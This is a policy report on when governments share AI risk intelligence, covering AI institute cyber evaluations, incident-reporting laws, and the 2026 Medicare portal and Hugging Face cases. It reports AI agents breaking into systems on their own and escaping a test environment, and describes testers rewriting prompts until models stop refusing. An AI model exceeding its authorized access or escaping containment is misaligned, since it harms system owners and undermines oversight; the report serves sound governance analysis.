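# When governments can share intelligence on AI risk

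## What AI risk intelligence is and who would share it

AI risk intelligence is information, secret or not, that a government has collected and analysed about serious harm that AI systems have caused or could cause. Several governments now run AI institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and learn things about them that other governments would like to know. Intelligence services and cyber agencies gather information about people who might misuse these systems. Governments share only some of this information with one another.

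The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) faced such a choice in April 2026. It had tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, could break into computer networks. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. According to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the company decided against a public release and brought together technology and security companies to repair vulnerabilities first.

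AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which it had to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to seize completely, which it estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute claimed only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network.

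Suppose an official in London holds this result before the public does. Sharing it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for cyber defence, is an easy decision. Deciding whether to share it more widely is harder. Canada and Australia also have weakly defended networks and could use the warning, but a government that employs hackers could use it as a hint about which model is worth stealing. The institute also depends on Anthropic to let it test the next model, and Anthropic might refuse after a careless leak. A state faces a disclosure dilemma when it wants others to act on what it knows but would expose its sources by telling them. Here the sources are Anthropic's cooperation and the institute's own test methods.

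The official may have little time before a model is released. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the dates for a private group's tests of an OpenAI model for biological risks: access on 26 October, preliminary findings on 30 October, a final report on 13 November and public release on 17 November. A government institute on the same timetable would have 18 days between its preliminary findings and the release.

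The British institute published a good deal about Mythos Preview, including the scores and their limits, along with advice for organisations.

### Intelligence, raw data and published science

In *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, the political scientist Walsh defines intelligence as the collection and analysis of information, whether public or secret, to reduce policymakers' uncertainty about a foreign policy problem. For AI, the definition has to be slightly broader, because the policymaker may be deciding something domestic, such as how fast hospitals must repair their software.

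A later test by the same institute shows how much analysis adds to raw data. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network in every completed run, while an older one failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A log of that size is raw data, which a minister cannot use until someone has analysed it.

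The score alone is not much better. The institute's analysts found that a misconfigured router had let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. They had also switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and nobody was defending the network. Knowing this, Peter Haigh of the NCSC could make a judgement that is intelligence in Walsh's sense. He called the result a significant step up but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

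Governments share both raw and finished intelligence. Walsh notes that the United States and China exchanged mostly raw intercepts about the Soviet Union during the cold war, while members of the European Union mostly exchange conclusions. Raw intelligence lets the recipient check the sender's reasoning, and it also reveals more about how the sender works.

Published science differs from both because the author does not choose who reads it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which compiles two years of the institute's test results, is meant for governments, industry and the public. The same finding can be restricted intelligence one week and a published result the next. After publication, a government can still share what the published version left out, such as the exact test tasks, but it can no longer use the main finding to bargain.

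### Five kinds of AI risk intelligence

Test results are the most familiar kind of AI risk intelligence. They record what a model could and could not do under stated conditions. A test run before the model's release is called a pre-deployment evaluation. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, classifies the results of such a test differently before and after release, because a company has far more to lose from a leak about a product it has not yet launched.

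Governments can also share test methods. These include the simulated networks, the software that runs the tests and the techniques for eliciting a dangerous ability, which means pushing a model to show what it can do. Test methods take a lot of work to make. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the Zero Energy network took five months to design, build and secure, and a partner that received a copy could skip most of that work.

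Incident reports describe past harm or near misses. In one case, mentioned in Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, Australian officials disclosed on 23 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own, had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files. Any government with similar portals had reason to want that report well before September.

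Threat assessments estimate which states or criminal groups could use AI to do damage, and whether they intend to. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a public warning that the newest AI models would greatly strengthen offensive hacking, as Reuters' *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns* (2026) reports. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) links the warning to a fear that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may soon catch up with American AI. The public text is general, and a version that named particular hacking groups and revealed how an agency had been watching them would be much more sensitive.

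Finally, forecasts concern abilities that no one has yet seen in a given place. Help Net Security reports that in December 2026 Haigh forecast that abilities like those of GPT-6 Astra would probably appear during 2027 in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. He based this on the four to six months by which open-weight models trail the leading models, a figure he took from the institute's reporting. The kinds of intelligence often overlap in this way, so a government that shares only a forecast may still reveal something about the tests behind it.

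### Senders, recipients and defection

The sender is the government that passes intelligence on, and the recipient is the government that receives it. In some arrangements, each government does both. In others, one mostly sends, and the other provides something else in return, such as military aid or diplomatic support.

Defection means breaking a sharing agreement, and it takes three forms. First, a government can withhold intelligence it agreed to share. For example, a state that wants its leading AI company to win foreign customers might leave a bad test result out of its reports to partners. Second, a government can distort what it sends by inventing or altering a finding, or by exaggerating how good its sources are. An AI institute could exaggerate simply by presenting a handful of hurried runs as a thorough evaluation. Third, a recipient can pass the intelligence to someone else without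 permission, perhaps to its own AI developers. Agreements usually forbid this through the third-party rule, also called originator control, which requires the sender's consent before intelligence is passed on. Walsh also discusses unintended leaks, in which the sender loses the secret because one of the recipient's officials secretly works for another state.

Whether a government's refusal to help a partner counts as defection depends on what it had promised. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to the news agency behind Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter to a parliamentary committee in which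 the institute's director described "long-standing arrangements", but these are with the developers rather than with the US government. The request also concerned access to the models, which the institute would have used to produce its own intelligence. A government can keep every agreement to share its findings and still leave a partner without models to test.

### Two states, a few states, all states

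A bilateral arrangement has two members. Scholars most often study the one between the United States and Britain, which have shared intelligence on a wide range of subjects since the Second World War. Two rivals might want a far narrower arrangement, such as an incident channel, which is an agreed line for telling the other government about a serious AI incident.

A plurilateral arrangement has a limited number of members who choose one another. The Five Eyes alliance is one, and the international network of AI institutes is similar, but newer and looser.

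Here, a multilateral arrangement means one that is open in principle to all states. An example from another field is the World Health Organization, whose members must notify it of disease outbreaks that may become an international emergency.

Writers define "multilateral" differently. Some apply it to any arrangement among three or more states, which would include both the Five Eyes and the World Health Organization. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, lists "multilateral governance" beside international standardization as something a country can take part in. In that usage, the word describes a country's engagement abroad more than the membership rules of any one body.

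Thurnherr points out that sharing with more actors makes a leak more likely, and a rough calculation shows how quickly the risk grows. If each recipient leaks a given secret with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* recipients leaks it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a Five Eyes member that tells its four partners runs a risk of about 8%, and a United Nations member that tells the other 192 runs a risk of about 98%. Real leaks are not independent and real partners are not equally careful, but evidence that sharing works among five governments is still weak evidence that it would work among 193.

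### Five conditions for sharing

Before one government passes AI risk intelligence to another, five things generally have to be true.

1. The sender has the intelligence, and the recipient believes that it does. The British institute could say something about Mythos Preview because it had tested the model. Most governments had not.
2. Each side gains more than it risks or gives up. A warning to Canada might prevent an attack that would spread to British firms, and London would weigh that against the danger of a leak and of Anthropic's displeasure.
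3. The effect on relative power is tolerable. States care about relative gains, meaning what they gain from cooperation compared with what the partner gains. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) notes that a state in the lead may refuse to cooperate on AI safety because a rival could use the cooperation to close the gap.
4. The sender expects a return. Under specific reciprocity the two sides exchange equal items at about the same time. Under diffuse reciprocity a government gives now and trusts that something will come back later. Britain kept sending intelligence to Washington after 1945 partly in the hope of American help with atomic weapons, as Walsh recounts.
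5. The sender trusts the recipient not to defect, or can control it. Control may take the form of hierarchy, in which a dominant state directs or inspects part of a partner's intelligence work.

This list organizes the literature and is not an established theory. Much of it follows the sequence of decisions in Walsh, where governments ask whether the intelligence is valuable, whether both sides would gain overall, how likely the other side is to defect and, if defection looks likely, whether hierarchy would be worthwhile. Relative power is not a separate step in his sequence; it comes from research on rivals instead.

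The list separates net benefit, relative power and expected return because any one of them can prevent sharing even when the other two don't. Two rivals may both be safer after exchanging incident reports, but one may still refuse because the other would learn more. Two allies may have no such worry and still stop sharing because one has sent test results for years and received nothing back. An economist might shorten the list by counting relative power and expected return as part of net benefit, since they are kinds of loss and gain.

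## How governments come to know about AI risks

The companies that build advanced AI systems hold most of the evidence about them. A developer has the model and the logs of what its agents did, while a government usually has only what the developer chooses to hand over. A government must obtain evidence before it can share it, and whether it can do so depends on domestic arrangements over which foreign partners have little say.

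*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in 2026 while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. In other cases, independent researchers found out first, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

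A government can ask developers for access to their models, test what is already on the market, require companies to report incidents, or use its police and spies.

### Testing models

The United States relies on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them, so every major US developer now takes part, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions that ordinary customers cannot buy, with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a criminal could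 do after defeating them.

The centre is small and has no permanent legal standing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the UK AI Security Institute receives, which implies roughly $80 million for the institute. By November the centre also had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, so foreign governments that used to read its findings for free now have to ask for them. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre also has a new name, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

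An executive order of 2 June added a second voluntary scheme. Defense One (2026) reports that the order requires a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). This makes it hard for an ally to know what Washington has tested for, or even what to ask.

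Britain's institute has more money but no legal power to demand a model. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British. It has since withdrawn that request, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had no part in either decision.

Once a model is on the market, a government can test it without anyone's permission. This works best for open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek that the US centre evaluated in 2025. But such a test comes too late to inform the decision about release, and testers of a closed model see only the version with safeguards on.

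The European Union has gone further in law. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office usually starts with a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act and can move to an evaluation under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. It sent its first requests on 29 August. The power to evaluate is still largely unused, and using it requires people who know how to test models.

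### Duties to report incidents

Reporting duties differ in what sets them off as much as in how fast they work.

| Where | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| California | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
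| New York and Illinois, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | State authorities | 72 hours |
| US federal government | Incidents involving developers' models, on White House instruction | Procedure still in preparation | Immediately |
| United Kingdom | No general duty specific to AI | None | None |
| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents on a company's network | Cyberspace authorities | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

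The European code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies show they comply with the Act, defines "undue delay" in days. It allows two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five after a serious cybersecurity breach and up to fifteen for some other harms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign.

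The legal definition of an incident largely determines what gets reported, since a 72-hour deadline is of little use if no incident meets the definition. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result: death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property. Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidance is not binding. California's SB 53 is narrower still on loss of control, which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws.

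Reports that companies file under American state laws also have to reach the federal government before they can be shared with other countries. If a company files one with California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, a federal agency has to receive it before deciding whether to pass it to the British or Australian government.

At the end of 2026, the US federal government had not settled whether companies must report AI incidents. In October Anthropic disclosed that models under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, responded that companies must disclose such incidents as a matter of national security. Its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.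 A week later three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, has said that mandatory reporting is possible. The task force has 120 days from 4 October to make its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. CNA reports that on 12 November its members were still discussing progress on a national reporting standard.

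Britain has done more to test AI models than to legislate on them. In 2024, Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* called the lack of a reporting system a gap in British regulation. Britain's AI testing institute can therefore know a great deal about how a model behaves in tests but still learn of an accident from the news.

China's government has wide powers over its own developers, and its rules treat AI incidents mainly as a matter of network security. Interim measures from 2023 require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration if they offer the public generative AI services that can sway opinion. The four-hour and one-hour reporting deadlines in the table, which are much shorter than the Western ones, come from general cybersecurity measures that took effect in November 2025. Those measures bind the operator of the network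 that suffers the incident, so a developer whose agent breaks into somebody else's system may not have to report it.

### Police, spies and insiders

Criminal investigators can seize records that a company would never volunteer, but only if they suspect a crime. The main US hacking statute requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, which Fischer and Presta observe is hard to apply when an AI agent acted on its own. The Justice Department set up an AI task force in October, and National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. Criminal investigations are therefore more likely to produce threat assessments than knowledge of how models fail.

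Espionage can give a government information about developers its own laws don't cover. It is the obvious way for the United States and China to learn about each other's models, and both also try to prevent it. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes a presidential memo that directs defence and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" on protecting models from theft and copying. For Britain or Australia, the most important developers are in an allied country, and getting caught spying on them would probably do more harm than the information is worth.

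Governments can learn about AI risks from insiders with relatively few resources. The EU's AI Office runs an anonymous inbox for engineers, contractors and compliance staff, which lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the source is (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

The first known breach of a government system by an AI agent acting on its own shows how long information can take to reach the affected government. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come mostly from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

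| Date | Event | Who now knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gets into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Nobody had noticed |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
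| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily sweep | Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency |
| 19 September | A minister's staff pass the news on | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach from New York, where it is still the 23rd | The public |

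OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patient records, and ministers called the impact minor. But the weakness in the portal stayed open for 88 days, and others could have found it in that time.

OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to finish its investigation and then give agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) cites Guardian reporting that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

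Australia and the United States already had a secure channel through the Five Eyes, but for up to 54 days they had nothing to share because OpenAI itself had not noticed the break-in. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew and had no clear legal duty to tell either government. An agreement between the governments could have saved time in that second period, but only in combination with an American reporting duty. If a 72-hour reporting deadline had started on 12 August, the US government would have heard by 15 August and could have warned Australia almost four weeks before the email arrived. The duty would also have had to cover a break-in that hurt nobody, which the state laws do not.

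Australia alone caused the last nine days of delay. A partner government would have called the Signals Directorate instead of writing to an inbox that staff check once a day, so a named contact for AI incidents, agreed in advance, might have saved most of that time. Arranging one would not have required a treaty, and Canberra could have given OpenAI the same phone number.

### The Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

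In July, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, noticed a break-in before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents had got out of their test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the incident to 9 July, and OpenAI's technical report puts the attack on Hugging Face on 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection to its agents on 20 July.

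On 31 July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them of incidents before these became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). OpenAI presumably told them before its own part became public, since Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. The AI Office later judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report at all, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official argues that the exemption ends when a model escapes the test and affects the European market.

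California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) found that the federal testing framework had no procedure for companies to report publicly on harm a model causes before its release. So the company gave a regulator in Brussels its clearest early notice of an attack by one American company's software on another American company.

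No agreement between governments could have stopped the attack, because it was over before anyone outside Hugging Face knew of it. The attacker was not identified until four days after the public disclosure, and the identifying evidence was in OpenAI's logs.

Sharing could have mattered more afterwards. Once the cause was known, developers began to look for similar cases. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 test runs and found three intrusions of its own, and OpenAI's review found the Medicare breach. If Washington had collected the technical traces in late July, it could have given its allies help that a press release does not, by sending them the traces with advice to search their own logs. Australia might then have found the intruder itself some weeks before OpenAI's email. This is far from certain, since the agents exploited different weaknesses in the two cases and the traces might not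 have matched.

### What developers will confide

Where access is voluntary, a company may respond to a careless leak by refusing the next test. Thurnherr warns that it may also withhold information that no law compels it to share. An institute that does not know what to ask for will not notice what is missing. An institute that shares a useful finding with many partners could therefore lose access to later findings.

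Developers have reasons to keep working with government testers. The testers bring classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that companies lack, and ABC News reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. The same companies have dealt with London, Washington and Brussels at once, so involving a second government has not in itself driven them away. But each company had either chosen to deal with those governments or had to obey them. A company that shares information with the British institute has not agreed to share it with every government Britain works with. It may also care more about when a finding comes out than about who receives it, especially before a product launch.

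Governments want control over publication as well. The Australian documents show that the security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Information Age also reports that ministerial staff worried the company would disclose the breach before the government was ready. If both sides expect confidentiality, a third government that needs the warning can easily be left uninformed.

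### The case for compulsory reporting

A legal duty to share information would make governments less dependent on companies' voluntary cooperation. Thurnherr notes that a cooperative relationship with companies loses some of its strategic value once an institute can compel them to share. A government with this power can also make a more credible promise to pass incident reports on to its partners, because the promise no longer depends on companies choosing to report.

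There is also a domestic case for mandatory reporting, because under voluntary disclosure a company that reports a failure gets bad headlines that a quieter competitor avoids. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) classes frontier AI as "security-critical" alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and some life-science research, and therefore argues for a legally mandated system. Kara's brief for GovAI proposes extending the existing duties to near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Both intrusions described above began in internal use or testing, so this change would matter more than a shorter deadline. Australia has moved in the same direction. Its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, including one to consider compulsory notification within set periods, according to UA.News' *Australia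 to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*.

Defining a reportable incident is hard. A narrow definition catches nothing, as California's has shown, and a broad one could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports from companies that run agents billions of times. The voluntary American practices of October may offer a middle course. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a control incident as significant action by an agent that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's limits or oversight. A near miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A company could still decide that its own case is not "significant" enough to qualify.

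Fear of liability is a better objection. If a report can become evidence in a lawsuit, lawyers will write it, and officials will learn less than they would have from talking to an engineer. Kara proposes trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The White House task force has discussed something similar for banks, energy companies and other critical industries that suffer AI-powered attacks. But such protection could make it harder for people harmed by an incident to get compensation.

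Early reports can also be wrong, and they can describe a security flaw that nobody has repaired yet. OpenAI's disclosure framework puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* describes the delay as deliberate, for security reasons. Security concerns are a reason to keep details from the public for a while, but a poor reason to keep them from the owner of the affected system, who can repair it. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to take the portal offline.

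A company cannot report what it has not noticed, even if the law requires it to report. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had not noticed the incident for up to 54 of the 83 days before its email, so rules about keeping logs and tracing agents, which Kara also recommends, could help as much as any reporting deadline. A duty to report to one government also does not ensure that other governments find out. If American law had required OpenAI to report in August, the report would have gone to American officials, and Australia would still have depended on them to pass it on.

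## What a government gains and risks by sharing each kind of information

If American officials had received a report on the Medicare breach in August 2026, they would have risked very little by passing it to Australia, because only Australia needed the warning and the weakness was in its own portal. Most AI risk intelligence is harder to share. More governments could use it, and the most useful version usually contains details that an attacker or a competitor could also use.

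### What the sender gains

A sender gains most directly when its partners repair a weakness it shares with them, since an attack on a Canadian firm can spread to British ones. Each additional country that repairs its systems adds to this gain, though a country with few links to Britain adds little.

Sharing also saves work. Thurnherr points out that the British and American institutes both have limited capacity, and that foreign institutes with early access to their research plans and test methods could work on open problems instead of repeating finished work. But some repetition is useful, and Thurnherr also warns of a research "monoculture" in which every institute relies on the same approach. Repeating a test with new questions can also make the results more precise. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide written by Canada's AI Safety Institute and published by the country's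 industry ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from 74% to 89%, so the test can't distinguish the model from one that scores 87. If a second institute tested the model on 100 similar questions of its own, the combined results would narrow the range.

Common standards mostly benefit countries that have AI companies of their own. Without common standards, a developer has to satisfy different testers in each country, or may move to the country that demands least. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran its first joint test of a model, using two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Members wrote down their methods and discussed how the differences affected the results. By July 2025 they had moved on to testing AI agents for fraud, hacking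 and leaks of sensitive information, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) describes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. The exercises show that institutes will compare methods, but it is unknown whether this has made developers' work any easier.

The remaining benefit Thurnherr identifies is credibility. Governments that host the leading AI developers know more about the dangers than other governments do, and the others may suspect them of keeping quiet to protect their industry. Openness can reduce that suspicion, but it is hard to say by how much, and a government that wants credit for openness has an incentive to share whatever information harms it least to disclose.

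### What the sender can lose

Leaked intelligence may help a rival state's developers catch up faster, or help criminals learn how to misuse a model. If the recipient is itself a rival, the sender may count even proper use of the intelligence as a loss.

Once a test's questions are public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. A high score is then weak evidence of how the model would handle a new problem. Canada's institute therefore proposes holding back a large proportion of the questions. If a government gives its full question set to partners, one careless upload can make the test unreliable, even if no attacker ever sees it.

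Developers who feel exposed may give an institute less access, though this is hard to observe from outside. In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without submitting it to AISI, which it had never done before. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports no motive, and no evidence links the decision to what the institute had published about earlier models.

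Finally, sharing takes staff time, and an institute that has announced a research strategy to ten partners may find it awkward to change course.

### How a warning can help an attacker

A test of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack usually starts with a model that refuses or fails. The tester rewrites the instructions, adds tools and gives the model more time until it succeeds or seems unable to. If it succeeds, the institute learns that the model could help with an attack, but it also now has a working method for getting the model to do so, which anyone else with access to the same model can use.

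A state that shares its best elicitation techniques, which testers use to find the upper limit of what a model can do, may also be helping the recipient improve its own models. A harmless example is the instruction to "think step by step", which researchers found made models do much better on many tasks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* notes that testers still use the phrase to find that limit, and that developers have built it into the standing instructions of some models.

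A test can be useful to an attacker even without the elicitation technique. Someone building a system to be good at hacking can use a well-made hacking test to check whether each change helped. Even a bare result can be useful because, as Thurnherr observes, leaked results can point hostile actors towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising.

Much of the institutes' work carries little of this risk. A test for biased or false answers does not help a weapons programme, and the software that runs a test is harmless without the dangerous tasks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* also cites early work on secure test environments that might let one government test another's model without revealing the questions.

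General advice about elicitation also seems safe to publish. The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has already published some. Its *Best Practice* (2026) advises testers who want to measure a model's upper limit to adjust their prompts over successive runs so that the model refuses less often. A criminal would do the same without being told. But an institute has to protect the specific prompts that work on a particular model.

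### Thurnherr's three tiers

Thurnherr's 2025 paper is the most detailed attempt to sort AI information by how safely an institute can share it. It concerns what the British and American institutes should give to the international network. For any item that would be useful to share, Thurnherr asks two questions:

1. Does it include information that is proprietary, meaning that it belongs to a company?
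2. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

Each answer can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the institute shares the item by default. If either answer is yes, it keeps the item from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally privately. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, it decides case by case according to domestic priorities.

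| Tier | What Thurnherr puts in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Evaluation standards, risk management standards, test software, definitions of an AI incident, lessons about running an institute |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Risk estimates and capability forecasts, detailed evaluation methods, preliminary research, results of pre-deployment tests once the model is out, results of tests done after release |
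| "High Trust": keep from the network by default | Results of pre-deployment tests before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, model weights and other trade secrets |

The framework is a conceptual proposal and uses no data on leaks or on what governments have exchanged. Thurnherr calls it provisional and says the categories need splitting. Another limit is that the questions don't consider how useful an item is after it passes the initial test of being useful. A finding that could prevent a national emergency therefore gets the same answer as one of mild academic interest if a leak of either would harm security.

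Several institutes have since published material that allows a rough check of the tiers. Evaluation standards look correctly placed. In July 2026 the network made its best practice guide public, which goes further than Thurnherr's proposal to share among members. The guide covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and uplift studies, which measure how much more a model helps a person than a source such as an internet search. The network does not give caution as a reason for these omissions, though they look cautious. It points readers to other public guidance on some of these subjects, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network's members will work on agents next.

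Forecasts have turned out to be easier to release than their place in the middle tier suggests. In May 2026, AISI reported that models' speed at cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Its estimate the previous November had been eight months. Thurnherr worries that a forecast could encourage someone to go after a model. A trend line probably does so a little, but a forecast that named the industry likely to fall first would be riskier to release.

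Canada's institute takes much the same position as Thurnherr on detailed evaluation methods. It holds back some questions so that developers can't train on them, and it would also withhold from the public any question sets about weapons or cyberattacks and any methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the question sets on weapons and cyberattacks. The institute lists the network's members among those who could receive the methods for defeating safeguards over a secure channel.

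Thurnherr's tiers work less well for pre-deployment results. In the same month as its forecast, AISI published results for a new version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too powerful for general release. The model took over the 32-step simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts and an industrial control system, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10. Under Thurnherr's tiers, an institute should have withheld such results even from friendly institutes. But Anthropic had announced the model in April, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* adds that partners already had the new version. The model's existence was no longer a commercial secret, and the scores didn't reveal the method. Public release is therefore a poor criterion for deciding which results to share. An institute would do better to consider whether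 the model's existence is still secret and how much of the method the result reveals.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) proposes that developers tell AI safety institutes about "precursory capabilities", the lesser abilities that a model shows on the way to a dangerous one, as soon as internal tests reveal them. Institutes would then share the findings with each other, because progress in one region can put another at risk. Security would tighten as a model approached an agreed red line, and the findings would be classified if necessary. A recipient that could not protect the findings would not receive them.

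Pistillo and Stix disagree with Thurnherr mostly because they assume protections that governments would have to build first, while Thurnherr judges the network as it was. Pistillo and Stix are right about timing, though, because a partner can prepare for a model only if it hears about the model before release. A result shared only at release has lost much of its value.

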